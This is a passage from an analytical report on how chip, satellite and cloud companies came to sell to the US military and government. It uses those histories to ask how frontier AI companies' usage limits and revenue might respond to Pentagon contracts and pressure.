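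Still, turning down VHSIC did not mean refusing military customers. AMD had entered national security work without coming to depend on it. When its spokesperson worried in 1991 about publicity that would make it "look like a major player in the military-industrial complex", the company was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits, as Heinrich points out.

For about fifteen years, American chip makers had wanted Washington to buy their products and otherwise leave them alone. Then Japanese competitors took much of the memory chip market, and the Americans asked for help. They got a trade agreement in 1986 and, soon afterwards, Sematech, a research consortium to which the government contributed $100 million a year and fourteen companies contributed $150 million. Intel and AMD joined, although the Defense Department was also a member, and Noyce became Sematech's first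 chief executive. Some in the industry worried that the government would try to direct the research, while some in government worried that the resulting chips wouldn't meet military specifications.

Later programmes tried to secure the military's chip supply more directly. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency began paying IBM for guaranteed access to secure American production lines through the Trusted Foundry programme. IBM gave up making chips anyway in 2015 and handed its plants to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. The first planned award, in December 2023, was $35 million for a BAE Systems plant that makes chips for F-35 fighter jets. In September 2024 Intel won up to $3 billion to make chips for the military, and a year later the government owned about a tenth of the company.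 Intel had been growing fast when it refused VHSIC, but by 2024 it had lost its lead in manufacturing and needed the money.

The government also had power over companies that did not depend on its orders. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, however little they sell to the Pentagon. The falling share in the table is good evidence that the industry came to depend less on government orders, but it is a poor measure of how much control the government could exert once it decided that chips were strategic.

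### How far AI resembles chips

Like chips, AI models have a large civilian market, so a frontier AI company's military sales could rise every year while their share of its revenue falls. Weapons builders in the 1970s also complained that military chips lagged behind civilian ones, much like the Pentagon official who worked faster at home with Claude.

But the chip makers started with the government buying everything, so its share could only fall, whereas frontier AI companies built their civilian businesses first. Texas Instruments grew out of its dependence on military sales, which is some reassurance for an AI company that already has other customers. We can't infer from that whether a company that starts with almost no military sales will come to depend on them.

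AI companies also have less reason to leave military work. A military chip often needed its own design and tests, which took engineers away from products with far more buyers. An AI company can sell the armed forces nearly the same model it sells to everyone else. But the Pentagon has less to offer a company that doesn't want the work, because it doesn't have to pay high prices to get a civilian product started, as the Apollo program did with chips.

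The largest difference between chip makers and AI companies is in their rules on use. Texas Instruments had no ban on targeting that it could later drop, and once it had delivered its circuits, it had no say over where the Air Force aimed its missiles. An AI company can write limits into its contract and train its model to refuse some requests. This gives the Pentagon a reason to press AI companies to change their rules, which it never had with chip makers, so the history of chips offers almost no evidence about how companies respond to that pressure.

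## Satellites: rockets, imagery and communications

Unlike a chip maker, a satellite company sells a service, which it can cut off, limit to certain places or refuse to certain customers. That makes satellites a closer parallel to AI than chips are.

SpaceX gets a smaller share of its revenue from the US government than it did in 2023, while Planet Labs, another American company, which photographs most of the Earth's land every day, gets a growing share from armed forces and intelligence agencies.

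### SpaceX went to court for military work

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to send people to Mars, but the Pentagon was one of its first customers. DARPA and the Air Force paid for early flights of its small Falcon 1 rocket. In 2006 NASA awarded the company $278 million to develop a cargo service for the International Space Station. In December 2008, when SpaceX was nearly out of money, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve deliveries.

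In April 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for ordering 36 rocket cores without a competition from United Launch Alliance, the Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture that launched the military's large satellites. They settled the next January, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to other bidders. By 2025 SpaceX was flying 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the military's main launch programme, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). So SpaceX sought national security work without being pushed, and became a dominant supplier itself.

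SpaceX has since moved from launching spy satellites to building them. Its Starshield service adapts satellites from Starlink, its internet network, for uses such as target tracking, reconnaissance and missile warning. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX was building hundreds of satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, under a $1.8 billion contract signed in 2021.

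Before selling shares to the public in 2026, SpaceX had to disclose how much it relied on its largest customer. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names this customer only as "Customer A", but *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (Phillips, 2026) identifies it as the US government.

| Year | SpaceX revenue ($bn) | Government share | Government revenue ($bn) | Share without xAI and X |
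|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10.4 | 25.2% | 2.6 | up to 35% |
| 2024 | 14.0 | 24.2% | 3.4 | up to 30% |
| 2025 | 18.7 | 20.9% | 3.9 | up to 25% |

SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, and his social network, X, in February 2026 and included their past sales in its totals. This lowers the government's share, because most of those sales were to other customers. The last column estimates the share without those sales, assuming that all the government's money went to rockets and satellites. The estimate is an upper limit, because the government also bought from the AI business.

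On either measure, the share fell even though the government's spending rose by about half. Revenue from Starlink's consumer subscriptions grew much faster, from $2.8 billion to $7.2 billion. SpaceX was becoming less dependent on government sales, much as the chip makers did in the 1960s. It still warns investors that the government can cancel contracts at any time, and that close ties to the American military may put off foreign buyers.

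### How imagery companies came to rely on defence

In 1993 the Commerce Department gave the company that became DigitalGlobe the first licence for a high-resolution commercial imaging satellite. The government soon became the industry's main customer. In 2010 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, awarded DigitalGlobe and its rival GeoEye contracts worth up to $7.3 billion over ten years. Two years later, facing budget cuts, the agency withdrew much of GeoEye's funding, and DigitalGlobe bought GeoEye. The agency's decision left the country with a single large supplier, which got more than half its revenue from the US government. DigitalGlobe later became part of Maxar, which renamed its imagery business Vantor in 2025.

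Former NASA scientists founded Planet Labs in 2010 to photograph the whole Earth with cheap, small satellites and sell the same pictures to many customers. By the year to January 2025, defence and intelligence customers were providing close to half of its revenue, yet in that year's annual report Planet contrasted its approach with that of older companies, such as Maxar, that mainly served national governments.

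| Period | Planet's revenue ($m) | Estimated defence and intelligence share |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 220.7 | 45% or less |
| Year to January 2025 | 244.4 | just under half |
| Year to January 2026 | 307.7 | about 60% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 94.2 | about 65% |

The totals come from Planet Labs' filed accounts, but the shares are estimates based on growth rates. Defence and intelligence revenue grew by more than 20% in the year to January 2025, according to Planet Labs' *PL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, and by more than 50% the next year, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). That year, sales to civil government agencies were flat and commercial sales fell, so defence customers accounted for all of the company's $63 million growth. The estimate for the latest quarter is total revenue minus the civil sales ($16 million) and commercial sales ($17 million)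 given in Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026).

Planet Labs' managers chose to concentrate on government customers, though weak civilian demand made the choice easier. In early 2024 the chief executive, Will Marshall, cited strong government demand and the shift towards AI-based products, and the company said it was "prioritizing investment behind these trends". When commercial sales fell two years later, MarketBeat reported that Marshall had expected it, by his own account, because the company was focusing on large government customers and agriculture was weak. A Norwegian contract for pictures of tropical forests had also ended.

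In the quarter to April 2026, Planet Labs' commercial sales rose by 20%, or about $3 million, from a year earlier, after the company changed its approach to agriculture. But it reported a much larger increase, of $24.7 million, from defence and intelligence. Planet had lost $123 million on sales of $244 million in the year to January 2025, so it was unlikely to wait for agricultural sales to grow.

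Planet made this shift even though it is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. That purpose is a "more sustainable, secure, and prosperous world", and managers can fit a good deal of defence work under "secure". Economic theory suggests that a promise in a charter should last longer than one on a website. Planet's promise has lasted, but it was too broad to keep the company out of defence work.

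A company can also depend on defence customers without depending entirely on Washington. Marshall described Europe as probably Planet's strongest area, and Sweden's armed forces signed a contract worth about $100 million for their own satellites. Several competing governments have less power over Planet's prices than a single government would, although only the American government licenses its satellites.

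### What a licence lets the government do

Since 1992, every American company that operates imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Columbia Journalism Review explains that the licence lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power called "shutter control". Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is hard to challenge as press censorship. The government has also used licences to limit image detail. Until 2014, companies generally couldn't sell images sharper than 50 centimetres per pixel, even when their satellites could take them. The Commerce Department then lowered the limit to 25 centimetres after lobbying by DigitalGlobe.

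The government has never formally invoked shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. This had much the same effect as invoking shutter control.

The American government also used its position as a buyer against Ukraine in March 2025. Ukraine had been getting Maxar's pictures through a U.S. government portal. When President Trump paused aid and intelligence sharing, Maxar said that the government had decided to suspend Ukrainian accounts, and that each customer decides how to share the data it buys. NGA confirmed the suspension, citing the administration's directive on support for Ukraine, and restored access within about a week. The suspension didn't require a decision from Maxar, because the government already owned the right to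 share or withhold the pictures.

Limits on pictures of the Middle East in 2026 lasted much longer. The US and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. On March 6 Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks, telling customers that it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians (Al-Monitor, 2026). On April 4 it announced that it would withhold images indefinitely, and said the government had asked all imagery companies to do this "voluntarily".

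Vantor gave a different account in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026), saying that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own controls, which it had reserved the right to use for years. The Pentagon said it did not comment on intelligence-related matters, and NOAA declined to comment when Columbia Journalism Review asked. So the only public evidence that officials asked for an indefinite hold comes from Planet.

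The request was voluntary, but Planet Labs had several reasons to comply. It held a government licence, and about 65% of its revenue came from defence and intelligence. It announced a $21.9 million contract extension from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in the same quarter, and it had a contract with the National Reconnaissance Office that was due to expire in June. None of this proves that Planet feared losing business. It had already delayed images twice before it reported the request, and it may have been worried about helping Iran find targets.

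The indefinite hold is harder to justify than the delays. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem. There was also no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company. Lair guessed that the real reason for the hold was embarrassment at what the pictures had revealed. Journalists had used satellite images to show damage to American bases and to investigate a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people.

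Marshall told investors in June that people had mischaracterised the policy. He said that Planet's "core customers" still had immediate access and that the purpose was to prevent publication that might endanger military operations. If they did still have access, complying cost Planet little revenue, because the customers who lost the most were journalists and researchers. It may cost more later, since Alta Grove reports that several competitors were using the hold as a selling point, and reporters had already turned to Airbus and the European Space Agency's satellites.

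### When the government needs the company

Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink after Russia invaded in February 2022, which gave Musk some control over where its troops had a working connection in combat. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

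Musk has also confirmed that he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Ukraine asked for this so that it could attack the Russian fleet. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, but later said that he would have agreed if the US president had ordered it.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never intended the service to be a weapon. The limits applied in the middle of a war, to an army that Washington was arming. The Pentagon did not publicly punish SpaceX, and that June it confirmed it had signed a contract with the company for Starlink service in Ukraine. No other company could have provided a comparable service, so the Pentagon had little to gain from a dispute.

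Starshield, SpaceX's military counterpart to Starlink, offered a way around the disagreement over military use of Starlink. Musk said in 2023 that Starlink should remain civilian, while the government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it. An AI company could similarly keep the limits on its public model and give the Pentagon a separate version to run without them.

During a public falling-out with Musk in June 2025, Trump suggested saving money by ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying astronauts to the space station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that it couldn't cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon or NASA. Neither man carried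 out his threat, and the government paid SpaceX about 15% more in 2025 than in 2024.

SpaceX tells investors in its prospectus that it may launch its own payloads before taking on more government work, because it wants to put data centres in orbit. It probably would not say this if it were afraid of the government as a customer.

### How much of this applies to AI

Satellite companies entered national security work readily, and SpaceX sued for the chance, but these well-known cases are a biased sample. Common Space, a nonprofit, is trying to stay out. It wants to build a satellite for humanitarian workers and journalists without relying on government money. It would need a legal home outside American control and enough money to build and launch the satellite.

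There is little evidence here of companies loosening their limits on military work, because SpaceX and Maxar never had a ban to drop. The Starlink case counts against the idea that military customers always weaken a supplier's limits, since SpaceX added a limit after it became involved in the war. Planet's hold was a different kind of change because it restricted civilian customers to help the military, and it would not appear in a company's rules on military use.

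SpaceX and Planet sold to many of the same government agencies, but the government's share of SpaceX's business fell while defence's share of Planet's business rose. The most likely reason is that millions of households wanted satellite internet, while far fewer farmers and insurers wanted daily pictures of the Earth. Frontier AI companies look more like SpaceX, because most of their customers are civilians. But a company whose civilian sales stalled while its training costs kept rising could come to depend more on defence work, as Planet did.

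AI companies are easier to replace than SpaceX, because the Pentagon already buys from several of them, while a rival rocket takes years to develop. An AI company that refused as Musk did over Sevastopol would therefore usually have less leverage.

American AI companies also don't need a licence to operate a model the way Planet needs one to operate a camera in orbit, although export controls can limit where they sell. Some AI safety proposals would require government approval before a company releases a powerful model. There may be good reasons for that, but it would also give officials leverage over the company in other disputes. The government has got much of what it wanted from satellite companies without ever formally invoking shutter control.

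## Search and cloud computing: Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google got into satellite imagery in 2004 by buying a company that the CIA's investment fund had backed. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, and in 2025 it dropped that promise. By May 2026 it had agreed to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. This is the fullest reversal by any large technology company so far, but it took about seven years. For most of that time, Google was taking on more Pentagon work while its promise about weapons was still in force.

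### Keyhole

In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit fund that invests the CIA's money in start-ups with useful technology. In February 2003 it backed Keyhole, whose software let people fly over a three-dimensional model of the Earth. The agency now called the NGA had the software running in the Pentagon within two weeks to support American troops in Iraq, according to In-Q-Tel (2003). Google bought Keyhole the next year (In-Q-Tel, *Google Acquires Keyhole Corporation*, 2004) and turned the software into Google Earth.

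Google wanted a mapping product for the public when it bought Keyhole, and it inherited the company's intelligence customers. Keyhole already sold to property firms, insurers and television networks too. The acquisition is sometimes cited as proof that Google belonged to the intelligence world from the start, but that reads too much into it.

### Project Maven and the staff revolt

By 2017 the American military had millions of hours of drone video and too few analysts to watch it. That April, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven to automate part of the job. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he asked for software for the campaign against ISIS that would detect and classify objects in video and alert an analyst. The software would learn from military footage in which people had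 labeled objects.

The team started with 38 classes of object. Its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, hoped that each analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that AI would not be "selecting a target" any time soon. But a better picture of the ground would help the people who select targets. The Intercept (2018) described better-aimed strikes on ISIS as a purpose of the project.

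Google joined the work in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. Under the terms, press releases could not name Google unless it agreed. When staff found out about the contract, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told them it was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) revealed that Google's sales team had put it at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. That $250 million would have been about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but about 6% of the cloud division's.

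The cloud division also wanted a part in the Pentagon's larger plan to move its data to commercial clouds. In the emails, a sales executive, Aileen Black, called Maven "directly related" to that plan. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she described as "priceless". In the decision rule's terms, these side benefits probably mattered more to Google than the contract's profit.

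News of the contract broke in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter that began by stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Google to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would hurt Google's "ability to compete for talent" (letter quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). About a dozen people resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) called the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On June 1, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

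Fortune (2021) estimated that the signers made up only about 4% of Google's workforce. This small minority could win because AI researchers were scarce and had other offers, and because giving in would cost Google little money immediately.

Their victory was limited. Google did not promise to give up other military AI contracts, and Maven continued with another supplier. In March 2019 a Google executive, Kent Walker, told staff that an internal ethics review had approved the arrangements with that supplier, according to The Intercept (2019). Although Google had stopped building the software that examined drone video, the supplier would still run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service.

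### What the 2018 principles allowed

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI principles. It said it would not build weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". But it promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

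Google told its cloud customers that it would forgo some government contracts because of these limits, but the limits left plenty of room for interpretation. Suppose Maven's software flags a truck, an analyst decides that the truck belongs to ISIS, and a drone destroys it an hour later. One reader could say that the software directly facilitated an injury, and another that its principal purpose was to reduce the analyst's workload. The principles did not settle which reading was right, and only Google had the power to decide.

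Such a rule is even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. The model's principal purpose is clearly not to hurt anyone, even if one of its thousands of uses is to rank targets. Google wrote its ban on the assumption that a company would know when it was building a weapon.

### From the CIA's cloud to the Pentagon's

Cloud companies rent out storage and computing power, so customers don't need their own data centres. Amazon was the first to sell this to American intelligence on a large scale. In February 2013 the CIA hired it to build a private copy of its public cloud. IBM, which had offered a much lower price, protested, and Congress's auditors partly agreed with IBM. Amazon then sued to keep the contract. The judge ruled for Amazon that October, and explained in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013) that IBM had no chance of winning because its proposal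 was so much weaker. Amazon, like SpaceX a year later, went to court for national security work that nobody had pressed it to do.

| Contract | Customer | Awarded | Reported value | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S | CIA | February 2013 | $600 million over four years | Amazon |
| JEDI | Pentagon | 2019, cancelled July 2021 | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Microsoft |
| C2E | CIA and 16 other intelligence agencies | November 2020 | Possibly tens of billions over 15 years | Reportedly Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle |
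| Nimbus | Israeli government | 2021 | $1.2 billion | Amazon and Google |
| JWCC | Pentagon | December 2022 | Up to $9 billion | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |

Washington Technology's *GAO sheds light on IBM-Amazon CIA battle* (2013) gives the value of the CIA's first contract. The CIA would not confirm who won its second, C2E, so the list of suppliers comes from press reports collected in Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

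Google's sales team had hoped that Maven would lead to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which the Pentagon wanted to award to a single supplier. Google dropped out in October 2018. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, it said that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked certifications for parts of the contract.

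Google's second reason suggests that it couldn't have won the JEDI contract, so its withdrawal was probably not the $10 billion sacrifice to principle that people often remember. Google's cloud had only a "moderate" government security rating, Firstpost reported, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher ones. Thomas Kurian, who later took over Google's cloud business, wrote that it "was not in a position to bid".

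Four months after promising not to renew Maven, Google was still looking for defence work. Google said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. Black said Google was "heavily pursuing" multi-supplier contracts with the government (Edwards, 2018).

The Pentagon awarded its JEDI cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019. Amazon challenged the award, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract after two years of dispute (Nix and Capaccio, 2021). Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), would have several suppliers. The Pentagon said at first that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its needs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels JEDI, Looks to New Cloud Contract*. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, disagreed,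 and promised in Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) that Google would "absolutely bid" if invited. He added that with several suppliers, Google could turn down any order that conflicted with its principles.

So the change from one supplier to several helped Google enter while keeping its ban. The Pentagon was buying storage and computing and did not need every supplier to accept every job, although a buyer with several suppliers can often ignore one that insists on limits.

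In June 2022 Google set up Google Public Sector, a subsidiary for government customers. Its chief executive said Google's work with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had inspired the subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Google Division Looks to Defense Innovation Unit as Model* (2022). That December, Google won a place on the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

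The $9 billion is a maximum, and the four companies compete for each order. If the Pentagon spent all of it by the planned end in 2028 and Google got a quarter, Google would receive roughly $400 million a year, or about 1.6% of its 2022 cloud revenue. So Google had entered national security work without coming to depend on it for revenue.

### Why hosting drew less protest than targeting

In 2021 more than 1,000 Google employees backed a question to management about how JWCC differed from JEDI, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally*. Four times as many had signed the Maven letter, although the JWCC contract's ceiling was hundreds of times the size of Google's share of Maven.

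One reason is that the engineers on Maven were working on a problem specific to the military. In October 2017, some of them visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the drone analysts who would test their software. An engineer who makes cloud storage faster, by contrast, helps hospitals, shops and the Air Force alike, and never sees what any of them stores.

Google also described the work as office administration, with Kurian writing that the Pentagon might use JWCC for personnel records, recruitment and medical records, as GovConWire reported. In *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022), the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, singled out Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to share battlefield information across the armed forces, and spoke of taking the cloud to troops on small coral atolls. The contract covered both the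 administrative and the battlefield uses.

The moral difference between hosting and targeting is smaller than the difference in protest suggests, because software like Maven's has to run somewhere. According to Google's emails, Amazon's cloud was already handling some of the project's work. Protest also depends on the customer. Hosting for Israel drew far angrier protests than hosting for the Pentagon, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 people, by the organisers' count, over sit-ins against its Nimbus contract with Israel.

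Cloud hosting later became the way AI models reached classified systems. It takes years to build a secret cloud and get it approved. Google went from a "moderate" rating in 2018 to authorisation for top-secret work by April 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Its authorised cloud product is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Once such a cloud exists, a language model can be installed on it without building another data centre, though the model still needs approval.

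Microsoft went first, giving American intelligence agencies OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud in May 2024, according to Bloomberg. Later that year, Palantir offered Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to spend a decade getting security certifications, because their cloud partners had already done so. Some Google employees had accepted hosting work in 2021 because it was not weapons work, but the military later ran AI on those machines.

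### Cutting off a customer

A cloud company can also withdraw its service if it finds out about misuse and its contract lets it act. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

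This is a clear but limited case of a company enforcing a restriction on a military customer without suffering great harm. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, and Israel has much less power over an American company than the US government does. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. An earlier review, in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It took leaks and journalists to uncover the phone recordings, and leaks are rarer from an air-gapped American network. The Guardian's sources also said that the unit had quickly moved the recordings and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may simply have continued there.

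Google and Amazon may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that, according to leaked Israeli documents, the Nimbus contract forbids the two companies from suspending or restricting the government's use of their clouds, even if that use breaks their standard terms of service. Google had said for years that Nimbus customers must follow those terms. If the documents are accurate, Google could object to a breach but could not cut the customer off.

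People familiar with the bidding told The Guardian that Microsoft also competed for Nimbus, and that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If so, Nimbus is a real example of the payoffs in the Calder and Marlow table, because the work went to the companies that set fewer limits. Microsoft gave up a share of $1.2 billion over several years, which it could easily afford.

### The end of the bans, and of DeepMind's condition

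On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of "Applications we will not pursue" from its website. The list was still there on January 30, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, Google called on democracies and like-minded companies to build AI that "supports national security".

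Google kept some of the old language, including commitments to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. But it no longer named any category of work that it would refuse outright. Google also said that it would consider whether a job needed custom research or could use "general purpose, widely-available technology". Under that test, Maven's object detector would receive closer scrutiny than Gemini, although Gemini can do far more.

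Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, was one of the two executives who signed the post. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, for a reported £400 million, the founders got a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis described the condition in interviews at the time. The founders also asked for an ethics board, whose members Google never named.

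The promise weakened as DeepMind became less separate from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving the laboratory more independence. In 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI group to form Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, a product that Google's cloud business sells to governments. TIME reported that about 200 of the laboratory's employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to drop its military customers, and that they had received no meaningful response by August.

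Neither side has published the 2014 terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke the condition, the founders waived it or it lapsed. Whichever happened, the condition failed as the theory of broken promises predicts. Only Google and the founders could have enforced it, and by 2025 the founders who remained were Google executives.

### Why Google came back

Google returned to national security work in two stages, possibly for different reasons. It resumed selling to the armed forces between 2018 and 2022, and it dropped the bans in 2025.

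The technology industry's change of heart began before the war in Ukraine, which is a popular explanation for it. In November 2021, three months before Russia invaded, Kurian promised to bid for JWCC. Google had told the Pentagon two years earlier that it was "eager to do more", according to a headline in Carahsoft's *Google Government IT News*, and had won a Pentagon cloud contract in May 2020, as ITPro's *Google aims to court US public sector with new division* notes. The war may have made staff more willing to accept the work.

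Revenue from military contracts alone fits the timing but not the amounts, since Google made the most effort for contracts worth a percent or two of its cloud sales. Competition with Amazon and Microsoft explains that effort better. Google was third in cloud computing, and its rivals had security ratings that it lacked in 2018. The whole federal government budgeted more than $90 billion for technology in 2021, according to Verdict, and a supplier that the Pentagon trusts with secrets will find it easier to sell to other cautious customers, such as a tax office or a bank. Google's behaviour also fits this explanation. It began pursuing shared defence contracts within months of leaving Maven, worked on its certifications, and in April 2022 publicly urged the government to rely less on Microsoft.

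The dates are less helpful for the second stage, when Google dropped the bans. It did so fifteen days after President Trump's inauguration, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended, as Dawn's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) points out. Google also had a lot to fear from the government. A judge had ruled in August 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Justice Department was asking the court to make it sell its Chrome browser. But there is no public evidence that the government threatened Google over the bans, and rivalry fits the timing about as well. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use a year earlier, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies in November 2024. Google itself cited "global competition" for leadership in AI.

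Politics and rivalry could both have played a part, and the order of events doesn't show how much each mattered. But the dates do show that Google didn't have to drop the bans to get back into military work. It had kept them for more than six years, through JWCC and its top-secret authorisation, and stayed at the frontier of AI throughout. The bans became a serious disadvantage only when the Pentagon began to want the AI models themselves. Google's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, announced in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), came five months after the company dropped the bans.

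Dropping them was probably so easy because staff had less power. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven says Google learned from the episode and closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that protesters had used to organise. Layoffs also made people more cautious, but Google's first mass layoffs came in January 2023, a month after the JWCC award, so they can't explain its return to defence work. When news of the classified Gemini deal leaked in 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, later rising to about 1,000. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

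## How much the contracts are worth, and what dependence on them does

The Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements are each capped at $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That amount equaled 2.5% of Anthropic's sales when it signed, but only about 0.2% ten months later, because its sales had grown nearly twelvefold.

### The ceiling against sales

The table uses revenue run rates, which scale up a recent month's or quarter's revenue to a full year.

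| Company | Date | Run rate ($bn) | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | over 9 | about 1.1% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | about 14 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | Late May 2026 | 47 | 0.2% |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | about 80 | 0.1% |
| OpenAI | June 2025 | 10 | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | over 20 | under 0.5% |

The first two Anthropic figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The next two are the company's own, as reported by Particle News, and the October figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced its June figure a week before its Pentagon award. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the December figure.

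A run rate can overstate a fast-growing company's revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue that year was $4.6 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to Sacra's summary of the company's prospectus. The contract ceiling, prorated to nine months, is $75 million, or 0.2% of that revenue, so the conclusion for 2026 doesn't depend on the run rate.

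The conclusion doesn't depend much on spreading the money over two years either. The Pentagon's announcements gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, so the Pentagon could have spent all the money in one year. That would double every share in the table, but Anthropic's would still have been under half a percent by late May.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, of which $100 million is about 0.03%. xAI is the exception, because a contract paying the full $100 million a year would have provided nearly a quarter of its sales. Bloomberg reported that it took in $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about $430 million at a yearly rate. Now that xAI is part of SpaceX, $100 million is about 0.5% of the combined company's 2025 revenue, although SpaceX has a lot of other government business.

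### What the Pentagon has committed

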